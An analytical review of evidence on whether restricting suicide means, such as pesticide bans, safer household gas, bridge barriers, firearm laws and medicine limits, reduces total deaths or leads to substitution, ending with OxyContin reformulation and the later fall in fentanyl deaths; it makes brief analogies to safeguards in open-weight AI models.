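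*Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) followed the ban for 12 years. Pesticide suicides fell from an average of 244 a month before it to 81 afterwards. The decline became steeper for about three years, without a sudden drop, which would fit farmers gradually using up their stocks. The study estimates 10,846 fewer pesticide deaths than expected from the earlier trend, a 48 per cent reduction, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 567 extra deaths to 29,715 fewer. Fitting the trend only to the years before the ban gave a similar estimate, with an interval that just excluded zero.

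Total suicides averaged 1,120 a month before the ban and 1,121 after it, but this is weaker evidence against the ban than it seems. If the ban prevented 10,846 deaths over 144 months, that is about 75 a month, or 6 per cent of all suicides, and a rise for unrelated reasons could easily hide it. One other method became far more common over the same period, but its sharp increase began in August 2008, and the people who died by it were mostly much younger. More than half of those who died by pesticide were 65 or older, compared with 7 per cent for the other method. Kim and colleagues infer that the pesticide ban did not cause the increase, and they are probably right, at least about most of it. But they go too far in reporting "no evidence" of substitution in general, because they tested the timing of only that one method.

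The location of the change is the most convincing evidence that the ban had an effect. *Trends in pesticide suicide in South Korea, 1983–2014* (Cha, Chang and colleagues, 2019) found that pesticide suicides among people over 70 in rural areas rose until the ban, then fell. In the largest cities, where few people have farm chemicals at hand, the existing decline continued. A recovering economy would not obviously produce that pattern.

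### The range across countries

The nine studies in Rubbo and colleagues' review, all from Asia, each found fewer pesticide suicides after a ban. In those that allowed for earlier trends, the reductions were 28 to 61 per cent for pesticide suicides and 7 to 45 per cent for all suicides. The second range is much more important, and it comes from three studies, from Taiwan, India and China. Only five of the nine studies measured total suicides.

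A ban alone cannot explain the top of that range. In China, pesticide suicides fell by 60.5 per cent and all suicides by 45.1 per cent. Pesticides accounted for between 15 and 51 per cent of suicides in the low- and middle-income countries that the review covers. Even at 51 per cent, a 60.5 per cent fall in pesticide suicides would lower the total by only about 31 per cent, so at least 14 of China's 45 percentage points must have come from something else. Urbanisation is an obvious possibility. In China's most urban areas, pesticide suicides were already falling before the bans and fell no faster afterwards, whereas in the least urban areas they had been rising and then began to fall.

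Taiwan is at the bottom of the range because pesticides were used in only about 12 per cent of its suicides when it banned paraquat. A 44 per cent cut in those suicides can lower the total by about 5 per cent, close to the 7 per cent that the study found for 2020. A separate study that ended in 2019 found no change in the total. In the Indian state of Kerala, pesticide suicides fell by 48 per cent, but total suicides rose by 3 per cent.

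### Licences, training and locked boxes

Many governments tried milder restrictions before banning pesticides. Britain began requiring a professional licence to buy concentrated paraquat in 1972, but recorded suicides with it rose from between five and ten in 1971 to 30 in 1977. Ireland introduced a similar rule in 1975 with no better result. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021), a review of 62 studies from 26 countries, describes these cases and concludes that bans reduced pesticide suicides more often than licences did. The numbers are very small, and Finland is a counterexample. After it began requiring a licence for one insecticide in 1960, suicides with that insecticide fell by roughly 80 per cent, though total suicides later rose. South Korea set rules for handling and labelling paraquat in 1999 and required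 farmers and sellers to take training. Cha and colleagues judge that this had little effect, since pesticide suicides stayed high through the 2000s.

Another idea was to lock pesticides up. A global campaign led by the World Health Organization in the mid-2000s concentrated on safe storage, according to *Banning highly hazardous pesticides saves the lives of young people* (2023), and the pesticide industry supported the approach. In pilot projects, farmers liked the lockable boxes, but no project was large enough to show whether the boxes prevented poisonings.

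*Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning* (Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of lockable containers in a farming district of Sri Lanka. The trial covered 180 village clusters, with 53,382 households and nearly 224,000 people, and a computer assigned half of the clusters to receive the containers. After piloting the design for four years, the team gave out 20,457 containers and checked that households had installed them. From then on they mostly used only posters and a reminder every six months, as a real programme might. Staff who did not know which villages had the containers tracked poisonings and suicides through hospitals, police and coroners for three years.

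| Outcome over three years, ages 14 and over | Villages with containers | Villages without | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide self-poisonings, fatal or not | 611 | 641 | 0.93 (0.80 to 1.08) |
| Suicides by all methods | 82 | 67 | 1.22 (0.88 to 1.68) |

The trial was big enough to detect a one-third reduction in poisonings but found no clear benefit. The containers may still have reduced poisonings by up to 20 per cent, or slightly increased them. There were too few deaths to show whether the containers did any harm.

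Poor use of the boxes is one explanation, and Pearson and colleagues stress that keeping pesticides locked up takes lifelong effort. At the end of the trial, 53 per cent of surveyed households in the container villages were locking pesticides away at least sometimes, against 5 per cent in the others. But many households no longer stored any pesticide, and the survey figures imply that nearly nine in ten of those that did used a lock at least sometimes. Perhaps the problem was that people at risk lived in the same house as the key. A safeguard built into an open-weight model has a similar weakness, because the person it should stop has full control of the model.

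### Household gas

The coal gas that suppliers piped into ordinary kitchens contained carbon monoxide. British suppliers gradually made it safer from 1958, and natural gas eventually replaced it. Kreitman's 1976 paper *The Coal Gas Story* made this the best-known case in suicide prevention. Lin and Lu (2011) recount in *Trends in solids/liquids poisoning suicide rates in Taiwan* that Kreitman showed total suicides fell along with gas suicides, because suicides by other methods did not rise to make up the difference.

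The figures that Lim and colleagues collected for England and Wales support his claim when the right dates are used. Between 1962–63 and 1970–71, gas suicides fell by more than four fifths and total suicides by a third. The total fell by 92 per cent as much as gas deaths did, so very little of the benefit was lost to other methods. But Lim and colleagues also compared each country one year before its change with about ten years after it, and on that measure suicides by other methods in England and Wales rose by 28 per cent. If gas accounted for 43 per cent of suicides at the start of that period, as it did in 1962–63, such a rise would leave roughly 60 per cent of the benefit.

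In a later reanalysis, which Lin and Lu also describe, Gunnell and colleagues examined the years 1950 to 1975 by age and sex and found that drug overdoses among women and younger men had offset part of the gain. Kreitman's result still holds, but in a weaker form than people usually cite.

Results in other countries were much less encouraging. Gas suicides fell in all 13 countries for which Lim and colleagues could calculate a ratio, but suicides by other methods rose in eight, fell in two and did not clearly change in three. England and Wales count as two of the eight, though they share one set of figures. The table's first two number columns are incidence rate ratios, and the last gives the change over the period the original study covered.

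| Place | Gas suicides | Suicides by other methods | Total suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 0.07 | 1.28 | down 33% |
| Switzerland | 0.48 | 0.89 | down 18% |
| Scotland | 0.10 | 1.57 | down 10% |
| United States | 0.14 | 0.99 | up 2% |
| West Germany | 0.03 | 1.26 | up 12% |
| Japan | 0.82 | 1.25 | up 20% |
| Netherlands | 0.03 | 1.66 | up 31% |
| Belgium | 0.13 | 1.39 | up 34% |

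In Belgium, suicides by other methods rose about ten times as much as gas suicides fell, and in the Netherlands two and a half times as much. Even if everyone who would have used gas had died in another way, most of both increases would remain, because suicide was becoming more common. Substitution could explain more in Scotland, where the rise in other methods was about three quarters the size of the fall in gas deaths. If all of that rise was substitution, the net reduction in suicides was only a quarter of the fall in gas deaths.

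### Do people switch or not?

Lim and colleagues think that deaths prevented by restricting one method generally do not come back by another. Across 29 restrictions on poisons of all kinds, including medicines and vehicle exhaust, deaths by the restricted method fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000 people, while the median change in deaths by other methods was close to zero. They also plotted the two changes against each other, reasoning that the slope would be −1 if every death came back by another method. The slope was −0.06, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.14. They attribute the rises in deaths by other methods to background trends such as the spread of cars and sedatives.

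That test gives no good reason to think that people switch methods, but it could easily have missed switching even if many did. The published line predicts the change in deaths by the restricted method from the change in deaths by other methods, instead of the reverse. Deaths by other methods varied about twice as widely, for many reasons, and this flattens the line. By a rough calculation from the published figures, complete substitution would have produced a slope of only about −0.2, and substitution of half the deaths about −0.1, both of which are inside the interval.

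Lin and Lu also found no general substitution in Taiwan, where poisoning suicides fell by about 70 per cent between 1983 and 1993 while other methods stayed flat or declined. They ended their analysis at 1993 because the choice of methods was simpler before then. Nearly every method became more common afterwards, and by 2010 Taiwan's total suicide rate was higher than in 1987. It would be unfair to blame pesticide rules from the 1980s for that rise, but someone who started from the later figures could reach a very different conclusion.

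The Sri Lankan evaluation and Gunnell's reanalysis of British gas, by contrast, both find partial substitution. In Sri Lanka, the bans saved about 940 lives in 2015 if there was no substitution, and about 500 if the study's estimate for total suicides is correct. The bans are justified in either case, especially as Pearson and colleagues report that Sri Lanka's restrictions reduced farmers' yields little or not at all. The question of substitution matters more for gas, because in some countries the answer determines whether there was any appreciable benefit.

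### How far to trust the reviews

The broadest summary is still the overview of 20 reviews that Steeg and colleagues published in December 2025. It concludes that pesticide bans lower both pesticide suicides and total suicides. The overview is inconsistent on gas. Its main findings mention evidence of method substitution, but a later passage cites Lim and colleagues as finding no overall evidence of it.

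Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews "critically low", a rating that sounds worse than it is. On the standard checklist they used, one critical weakness lowers a review to moderate, and two or more lower it to critically low. The two most common faults were not registering a plan in advance and not explaining why each rejected study was left out. A review with these faults may still be correct, but readers can't check whether the reviewers picked the studies that suited them. Four of the 12 appeared before the main public register for such plans launched, or within two years afterwards, so nobody could have expected their reviewers to use it.

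A review's high rating is an equally poor guide to the strength of its evidence. One of the three top-rated reviews, on preventing suicide on roads, found no eligible studies. Another, Rubbo and colleagues' review of pesticide bans, included nine studies, of which only one had a low risk of bias in every respect and five had a high risk in at least one. Steeg and colleagues did not grade the 179 underlying studies themselves.

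The review evidence on pesticides is still better than on most topics. Four of the nine reviews that cover them were rated moderate or higher, and those four broadly agree. However, they share many of the same studies, so they are not four independent confirmations; 15 of Lim and colleagues' 23 pesticide studies also appear in the main earlier review. A small group of researchers, including Gunnell, Knipe and Eddleston, wrote many of the original studies and two of the reviews. The same researchers also helped run the locked-storage trial and plainly reported its disappointing result, which is somewhat reassuring.

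## Barriers, firearms, medicines and vehicle exhaust

Pesticide bans and the replacement of household gas each affected a common method of suicide across a whole country. Most other restrictions are narrower. A barrier covers one bridge, a firearm law may cover only new purchases, and a pack limit leaves the medicine on sale. Their effect on total deaths is smaller and harder to detect, and many studies did not measure it.

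### Barriers

Barriers at bridges, cliffs and railway platforms greatly reduce suicides at those sites. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies, all from high-income countries. In the 14 that tested a restriction on its own, suicides at the protected sites fell by 91 per cent (rate ratio 0.09, 95 per cent interval 0.04 to 0.21).

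The usual objection is that people will go to another site. The rate at nearby sites of the same type, such as another bridge within 10 kilometres, was practically unchanged (rate ratio 0.99), but only six studies had such data and the interval runs from 0.72 to 1.38. At sites of a different or unspecified type the ratio was 1.19 (0.90 to 1.58), so some displacement there is quite possible. Deaths by the same method across the whole area fell by 23 per cent. The pooled figures do not adjust for population growth, which raises later counts and exaggerates any displacement.

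The same research group's 2013 paper, *The effectiveness of structural interventions at suicide hotspots*, was less reassuring. Pirkis, Spittal and colleagues found an 86 per cent fall in deaths at the protected sites but a 44 per cent rise at other jumping sites in the same cities. These percentages have different bases, so the numbers of deaths give a clearer comparison. By a simple count, in the cities with data on both, deaths fell by about 2.9 a year at the protected sites and rose by about 0.8 at the others, so displacement cancelled roughly a quarter of the benefit. Steeg and colleagues, who finished their searches before the newer analysis appeared, still cite the 44 per cent rise as a reason to keep watching nearby sites.

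That rise came mostly from one bridge in Toronto. Four years after the city built a barrier there, researchers found no fall in jumping deaths across the city, because deaths at other bridges had gone up. *Did the suicide barrier work after all* (Sinyor, Schaffer and colleagues, 2017) repeated the analysis with 11 years of data from before the barrier and 11 from after. Adjusted for population, deaths at the bridge fell from 9.0 a year to 0.1, and the early rise at the city's other bridges had disappeared, with deaths there going from 9.6 a year to 10.0.

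Sinyor and his co-authors think news coverage caused part of it. Between 1998 and 2003, 207 articles discussed suicide at the bridge, and more coverage in one year tended to precede more deaths at Toronto's bridges in the next. But more coverage also tended to precede fewer deaths from jumping off buildings, and it had no clear relationship with jumping deaths overall, so it may have changed where people died more than how many died.

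BMJ Group's *Findings highlight the importance of barriers to prevent suicides by jumping* reports that suicides at San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge fell by 73 per cent in the first year after workers finished installing safety nets. That is encouraging, but Toronto's history is a good reason to be careful with early results.

Suicides at an Auckland bridge increased fivefold after the city removed its barrier, according to *Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide by jumping from high-risk bridges*. A general decline in suicide can't explain this increase, though it could make a new barrier look effective.

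The results from Melbourne depend more on statistical assumptions. *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* (Dwyer, Spittal and colleagues, 2023) covers every jumping suicide in Victoria from 2000 to 2019. One bridge accounted for 41 per cent of them before work on a barrier began in 2009, and for none after the barrier was finished in 2011. The paper reports a 65 per cent fall in jumping deaths across the state and no displacement. Yet deaths at places other than bridges rose from 93 in the 110 months before the work to 143 in the 105 months after it, an increase of about 60 per cent in the yearly number. In the paper's model, this increase comes from population growth and a steadily rising trend. That may be right, but one state's data can hardly separate a rising trend from displacement, and the true benefit could be much smaller than 65 per cent.

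### Why a local effect can disappear in the total

Too and colleagues could estimate the change in suicides by all methods from only six of the studies they pooled, which gave a rate ratio of 0.97 (interval 0.83 to 1.14). In Victoria the ratio was 1.01, even though jumping deaths were far below the projected trend. Such results would be expected even if barriers save lives, because the places they protect account for so few deaths. An Australian study that Too and colleagues cite put the share at 1 per cent of all suicides.

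Toronto had about 248 suicides a year before its bridge barrier, which prevented about nine a year at the bridge, or 3.6 per cent of the city's total. Chance alone makes a yearly count of that size vary by about 16. Even the difference between two 11-year averages has a standard error of nearly seven, so a true fall of nine could easily look like no change. Toronto's total fell by 36 a year, but the barrier can explain at most a quarter of that.

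The small numbers also make it hard to rule out substitution. Gratzer's *From the Editor* summarises a longer study by Sinyor's team, which followed the city to 2020 and estimated that the barrier had saved 150 lives. That is about nine a year, so the estimate treats nearly the whole fall in deaths at the bridge as lives saved. The study found no significant change in suicides by other methods, but its best estimate was a rise of 4 per cent. Other methods accounted for roughly 214 deaths a year, and 4 per cent of that is nearly nine, enough to cancel the whole benefit, though the rise may well be due to chance.

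Other evidence on total suicides is thin and mixed. In Washington, DC, suicides at one bridge fell from 3.7 to 0.2 a year after the city put up a fence, and the citywide total fell from 76.4 to 71.6, according to *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*. The citywide drop of 4.8 was larger than the 3.7 suicides a year at the bridge before the fence, so something else must have contributed. Pirkis and colleagues describe a less favourable comparison of 3,116 American counties, in which those near an unprotected landmark bridge had more jumping suicides but no higher suicide rate overall. People may have jumped instead of using another method, or the bridges may have raised the overall rate by too little to detect.

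The number of reviews makes the evidence look broader than it is. Ten of the reviews in Steeg and colleagues' overview cover jumping, but together they contain only 22 different studies. Steeg and colleagues put the overlap at 35 per cent, on a scale where anything above 15 is very high. By the standard formula for that measure, the average study appears in about four of the ten reviews. The 2013 and 2025 analyses, for example, both include bridges in Auckland, Bristol and Toronto.

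### Firearms

Firearms account for more than half of suicides in the United States, so restricting them could visibly reduce the total, but the evidence so far suggests that most laws achieve little. In *Systematic review of the impact of interventions changing access to lethal means*, Shank, Smolenski and colleagues (2025) screened 8,522 records and included 36 articles. They required each study to follow a comparison group over the same period, which is stricter than a before-and-after comparison. Most of the articles concerned firearm laws, nearly all of them American. Stricter laws were associated with a small reduction, if any, in firearm suicides or total suicides.

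These studies compare whole populations, so they cannot show whether a law kept a gun from anyone who would otherwise have died. States that pass strict laws also differ from other states in many ways. Shank and colleagues found no high-quality randomised trials. Steeg and colleagues suggest that a real effect might look small because data on gun ownership are poor and because a household that already has several guns may keep some of them regardless of the law.

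Gun ownership may affect suicide rates more than the average gun law does. Lim and colleagues cite American research in which a 10 per cent fall in firearm ownership was associated with a 4.2 per cent fall in firearm suicides and a 2.5 per cent fall in all suicides. Given firearms' share of all suicides, the overall fall is about what one would expect if hardly anyone switched to another method. But places where people give up guns may also be changing in other ways that affect suicide.

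Australia tightened its gun laws and bought back weapons in 1996. Firearm suicides then fell significantly, with no evidence that people substituted other methods, according to *Firearm use risk factors and access restriction among suicide decedents*.

Lange, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting the impact of means restriction on the suicide mortality rate*, used the Australian result to forecast what similar laws could do in the Americas. They modelled restrictions on firearms or pesticides in countries where either causes at least 40 per cent of suicides in either sex. They forecast that by 2030 the region's suicide rate would be 20.5 per cent lower for men and 11.1 per cent lower for women. Lowering the threshold to 20 per cent adds little, but it brings in only Uruguay and Trinidad and Tobago, which have small populations. The firearms forecast relies on one country's experience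 and assumes that the Australian law caused any change in other methods that followed it. It is therefore more useful as an illustration of how much a method's share of suicides matters than as a prediction.

A method's share of suicides also explains a disappointing result among young people. One review that Steeg and colleagues cover included six studies of firearm policies and youth suicide. Firearm suicides fell in five and rose in one, but total youth suicides did not fall. The reviewers attribute this to how few young people in those countries used firearms. When a method is that rare, a fall in its use could easily go unnoticed in the total, and so could a small shift to other methods.

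Two armies provide clearer tests, because each changed access to guns for a well-defined group. In 2006 the Israeli army stopped letting many soldiers take their weapons home at weekends. Gad Lubin and colleagues reported in 2010 that suicides among its young soldiers then fell by about 40 per cent. The army introduced other prevention measures around the same time, but most of the fall was in firearm suicides at weekends. Weekday suicides did not change significantly, though better counselling would probably have reduced them too. These numbers are small, as the army had only a few dozen suicides a year.

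Switzerland roughly halved its army in a reform that began in 2003, which left fewer men with a service weapon at home. A 2013 study by Thomas Reisch and colleagues found that firearm suicides and total suicides had fallen among men aged 18 to 43. They estimated that suicides by other methods offset about 22 per cent of the fall in firearm suicides.

### Medicines

Britain limited pack sizes of paracetamol and aspirin-like painkillers in 1998. One review in Steeg and colleagues' overview covers 12 British studies of the change. Hospital admissions for self-poisoning fell by 11 to 31 per cent in five of the six studies that counted them. Only three studies examined deaths, and their results were mixed. Many of the 12 studies followed the change for just one or two years.

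Later figures are more favourable. Lim and colleagues report that paracetamol suicides in England and Wales fell from 149 in 1997 to 69 in 2009. Suicides by all other methods barely changed in the first five years. But deaths from other medicines and poisons also declined, so the pack limits may not explain the whole fall. Even if they do, 80 fewer deaths is less than 2 per cent of the 4,830 suicides in 1997. The studies of British painkillers are at least well designed. They include all four of the interrupted time series in Lim and colleagues' review.

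Withdrawing a medicine has a larger effect on deaths from that medicine. Between 2005 and 2007 Britain phased out co-proxamol, a prescription painkiller, and suicides with it in England and Wales fell by 96 per cent. Other suicides fell by 8 per cent over the same period, with no sign that people switched to other methods. Total suicides fell from 4,883 in 2004 to 4,528 in 2010, but the decline was not statistically significant.

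The effect on total suicides is easier to see where the medicine was a common method. Australia restricted prescriptions of barbiturates, an older type of sedative, in 1967. By 1970, drug suicides and total suicides had each fallen by 2.8 per 100,000 people. This suggests that people did not switch to other methods, although Brisbane, for one, made its household gas safer in the same year. Total suicides also fell in Sweden after it restricted barbiturates. In Japan, they fell at first but rose again after 1970.

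Some medicines that can be used for suicide also treat depression, so restricting them could increase the number of people who want to die. A review of youth suicide found two studies of limits on prescribing a common class of antidepressants to people under 20. Neither overall suicides nor hospital admissions for self-harm fell.

### Vehicle exhaust

Catalytic converters, which countries required mainly to reduce air pollution, remove most of the carbon monoxide from car exhaust. Exhaust suicides fell by between 57 and 73 per cent over about ten years in England and Wales, Scotland, Switzerland and Denmark, according to Lim and colleagues. They barely changed in the United States and rose in Australia and Japan. Japan's early standard was weaker, and more people were buying cars. The rules also applied only to new cars, so old ones stayed on the road for years. A new AI rule would similarly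 not cover open-weight models already in circulation.

In England and Wales, exhaust suicides fell by 1.5 per 100,000 people between 1992 and 1998, while total suicides fell by 0.9. Suicides by other methods therefore rose, offsetting about 40% of the fall in exhaust suicides. In Scotland, the total had returned to its old level by 2003, so the rise in other methods was as large as the fall in exhaust deaths. Complete substitution could explain this, but so could an unrelated increase in suicides by other methods. Switzerland's total fell by almost three times as much as its exhaust deaths, so restrictions on exhaust cannot explain the whole decline.

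### Why many people do not switch

Researchers usually argue that restrictions do more than delay deaths because suicidal crises are often short and many people have one particular method or place in mind. If people are attached to one method, a restriction can help even when the wish to die persists, but only if it removes that method.

The evidence that suicidal crises are short comes mainly from interviews with survivors. In a study published in 2001, Thomas Simon and colleagues interviewed 153 young people in Houston who had survived nearly fatal suicide attempts. About a quarter said that less than five minutes had passed between deciding and acting. Such interviews leave out the people who died, who may have planned for longer, and survivors may misremember. The crisis may also last longer than the time between decision and act, because someone may think about suicide for weeks before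 deciding suddenly.

Access clearly affects which method people choose, as Sarchiapone, Mandelli and colleagues (2011) concluded in *Controlling Access to Suicide Means*, but we cannot infer from this what people do when a method is no longer available. Researchers have looked at how far people travel for signs of attachment to a particular site. In Victoria, people who died at the Melbourne bridge had travelled a median of 14.9 kilometres from home, against 3.1 kilometres for other bridges. Dwyer and colleagues take this as a sign that the bridge had a special attraction. It may have had one, but the comparison exaggerates it, because most people live closer to one of the many other bridges.

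The evidence from after the barriers went up is better. In Toronto, deaths at bridges within walking distance of the protected one fell from 6.3 a year to 5.0. They would have more than doubled if most of the people who would have died at the protected bridge had walked to one of the others instead.

People who survive a jumping attempt rarely go on to die by suicide, according to research that Pirkis and colleagues cite. The best-known follow-up, Richard Seiden's 1978 study, covered 515 people whom police and others had stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. After an average of some 26 years, about 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes.

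Seiden's finding is good evidence against the belief that a suicidal person will inevitably find a way, but weaker evidence about the effect of barriers. People whom a police officer can reach in time may be more ambivalent than those who act at once. Being stopped also brings attention and often treatment, whereas someone who turns back at a barrier may tell nobody. Seiden relied on death records, which can miss people who moved away or whose suicide a coroner recorded as an accident. The long-term figures for total deaths avoid these selection problems, but for most barriers they are too imprecise to show whether the barrier reduced deaths overall.

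### The restrictions compared

The table includes the pesticide and gas results for comparison. Its last column rates the evidence on total deaths, which is often much weaker than the evidence on deaths by the restricted method. The ratings are judgements that take account of study design, the width of the intervals and other changes at the time.

| Restriction | Deaths by the restricted method | Total deaths | Substitution or displacement | Evidence on total deaths |
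|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide bans, Sri Lanka, 2008–11 | Down 51% against trend | Down 14% against trend | Offset about half the benefit | Moderate |
| Pesticide bans, South Korea, 2011–12 | Down 48%, but interval includes no change | No lasting fall in the average | Unclear | Weak |
| Pesticide licences | Mixed | Rarely measured | Unclear | Very weak |
| Locked pesticide storage, Sri Lanka | No clear change in poisonings, fatal or not | No clear change | No reduction to offset | Randomised trial, but few deaths |
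| Safer household gas, England and Wales | Down more than 80% | Down 33% | Partial | Moderate |
| Safer household gas, other countries | Down | Down in some, up in others | Unclear, possibly large in Scotland | Weak |
| Barriers | Down 91% at the site, 23% across the area | No detectable change | Little at similar nearby sites, possible elsewhere | Weak, because the expected effect is tiny |
| Firearm laws, mostly American | Small fall, if any | Small fall, if any | Unclear | Weak |
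| Weapons kept on base, Israeli army | Down, mostly at weekends | Down about 40% among soldiers | Little sign | Moderate, with small numbers |
| Smaller army, Switzerland | Down | Down among men aged 18–43 | Offset about 22% | Moderate |
| Paracetamol pack limits, England and Wales | Mixed at first, later down 40% | Expected effect below 2% | Little sign | Weak |
| Co-proxamol withdrawal, England and Wales | Down 96% | Down 7%, not significant | Little sign | Weak |
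| Barbiturate restrictions, Australia, Sweden and Japan | Down 28% to 83% | Down at first, later up in Japan | Little sign | Weak |
| Catalytic converters and exhaust standards | Down 57% to 73% in some countries, flat or up in others | Mixed | Up to four tenths in England and Wales, possibly complete in Scotland | Weak |

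## How drug users and attackers adapt to restrictions

Suicide is a favourable case for means restriction, because many suicidal crises pass and many people never look for a second method. Someone addicted to a drug will want it again the next day, and a terrorist may pursue the same aim for years, so both have time to find an alternative. Most of the evidence on drug users and terrorists is observational, as it is for suicide.

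### A painkiller that became harder to misuse

OxyContin is an opioid painkiller that releases its active ingredient, oxycodone, slowly over 12 hours. Each pill therefore holds a large dose, and many people had learned to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping the original pill and replaced it with one much harder to tamper with. Patients who took it as prescribed got the same pain relief, so this restriction targeted misuse unusually well. It also covered the whole United States, and within a year pharmacies had almost none of the old pills left.

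Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014, but deaths involving heroin more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. The timing suggests that people switched to heroin but doesn't prove it, because state and federal authorities were also closing corrupt pain clinics and monitoring prescriptions in those years.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states to test whether reformulated OxyContin drove people to heroin. If it did, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse of the original pill had been most common. In a national survey, the misuse rate in 2004–09 ranged from 0.26 per cent of people in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island. Before 2010, heroin deaths had almost no relationship to these rates. From 2011, deaths rose faster in states with more earlier misuse. By 2013,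 a state with an earlier misuse rate one standard deviation higher had about 0.6 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people than it would otherwise have had, compared with an average of only about 1.1 before the change.

Several checks support this reading. General painkiller misuse did not predict the rise in heroin deaths, cocaine deaths showed no similar pattern up to 2013, and leaving out Florida, which had the most notorious pain clinics, made little difference. The paper's best-known estimate, that the new pill accounts for up to 80 per cent of the national rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013, is less certain. It relies on calculating what would have happened in a state where nobody had ever misused OxyContin, and no such state existed.

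Total overdose deaths did not detectably fall in the first three years. Alpert and colleagues conclude that substitution "completely unraveled the benefits" of the new pill. That claim is stronger than their estimates support. Most of them suggest a small rise in total deaths, but they are too imprecise to rule out a modest fall.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached a similar result from the timing of changes in drug use and deaths. They searched monthly national data for the point where each trend changed, using a statistical procedure that did not include the new pill's release date. Oxycodone use stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids that the government tracks turned downward that quarter. Heroin deaths also rose most in states that already had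 both a large heroin market and heavy oxycodone use. The researchers found no decline in combined opioid and heroin deaths, and concluded that each opioid death prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

The earlier formula shows how a restriction can fail this badly. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in which a third had replaced it with other drugs, mostly heroin, and only 3 per cent had stopped using drugs. If so few people quit, a replacement only 3 per cent deadlier than the original cancels the benefit, and heroin is deadlier by much more than that. The survey probably understates how many people quit, because it sampled people in treatment programmes and missed anyone who stopped without help.

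### How large was the effect?

Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison of states to 2017 and found that the new pill had led to more overdose deaths. A state where earlier misuse was one standard deviation higher had 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2017, when the national rate was about 22. Some experts had hoped that the new pill would eventually save lives because fewer people would become addicted, but the number of people entering treatment for the first time did not fall. In Powell and Pacula's account, the new pill sent customers to illegal dealers, the larger market attracted more supply, and dealers began to mix in fentanyl, a much more potent synthetic opioid.

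That may be right, but the 2017 figure is less certain than the 2013 one because other differences between states had more time to affect the result. For example, fentanyl spread first in the eastern states, and two of them, Rhode Island and West Virginia, had some of the highest rates of OxyContin misuse in the country. But Powell and Pacula point out that neighbouring states often had very different rates of misuse.

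A more basic dispute is about what people switched to. OxyContin was only one brand of oxycodone, and its patent had lapsed in 2004. In *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, Zhang and Guth (2021) used records of every oxycodone sale, which a court had recently released. They found that OxyContin made up 3 per cent of oxycodone pills sold from 2006 to 2012, or about 20 per cent by strength. After the reformulation, sales of generic oxycodone rose most where OxyContin misuse had been common, replacing roughly 68 per cent of the lost OxyContin in those areas. Zhang and Guth found no overall effect on opioid or heroin deaths. Heroin deaths did not rise significantly until 2012, and they rose where generic oxycodone had been widespread. When Zhang and Guth left generics out of their model, they reproduced the earlier result.

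This challenge is serious but not decisive. Zhang and Guth had no survey question about generic oxycodone, so they estimated its misuse by combining local sales with answers about another brand. Places that used a lot of one kind of oxycodone also tended to use a lot of the other, which makes the two effects hard to separate. In one of their checks, Alpert and colleagues measured each state's supply of all oxycodone, including generics, and found the same rise in heroin deaths, which fits either account.

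Graham, de New and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, traced a third route, which was switching to a rival painkiller. Opana ER was just as easy to misuse, and by January 2012 its growth equalled 41 per cent of the national fall in OxyContin. The share was close to 100 per cent in Tennessee and about 3 per cent in Maine. When Opana's maker later changed its pill too, the states that had used Opana most saw a second wave of heroin deaths. The researchers estimate that heroin deaths might have grown by up to 33 per cent less from 2009 to 2016 if both companies had changed their pills at the same time.

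*Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* (Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues, 2024) compares how well two dates explain West Virginia's shift towards deaths from illegal opioids. The peak in shipments of all prescription opioids, in the third quarter of 2011, fitted somewhat better than the arrival of reformulated OxyContin a year earlier. This is weak evidence because it comes from one state and the two dates are so close together. The study also measured each drug's share of opioid deaths, so it cannot show whether total opioid deaths changed.

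These papers disagree about whether the new pill did great harm or hardly any, but none of them reports a fall in total overdose deaths. In 2020, a panel advising the US Food and Drug Administration agreed that the new pill had reduced the most dangerous forms of misuse but found no clear evidence that it had reduced overdoses (Los Angeles Times, *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say*). Alpert and colleagues suggest that treating addiction would have worked better, because people who no longer crave opioids would not seek a substitute. They did not test this, and they add that restricting the substitutes as well might also have worked better.

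### A restriction further up the supply chain

Deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs are a counterexample. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) reports that these deaths peaked at 76,000 in 2023 and that the annual rate had fallen by more than a third by the end of 2024. Total overdose deaths also fell, by about 27 per cent in 2024 according to provisional figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, so other drugs did not make up the difference.

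Vangelov and colleagues think the main cause of the fall in US overdose deaths was a shortage of the chemicals that traffickers need to make fentanyl. Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) links the shortage to tighter controls in China and reports that fentanyl became both scarcer and weaker. The best evidence is that deaths fell at about the same time in Canada, which has very different drug policies and would hardly have been affected by a new American treatment programme.

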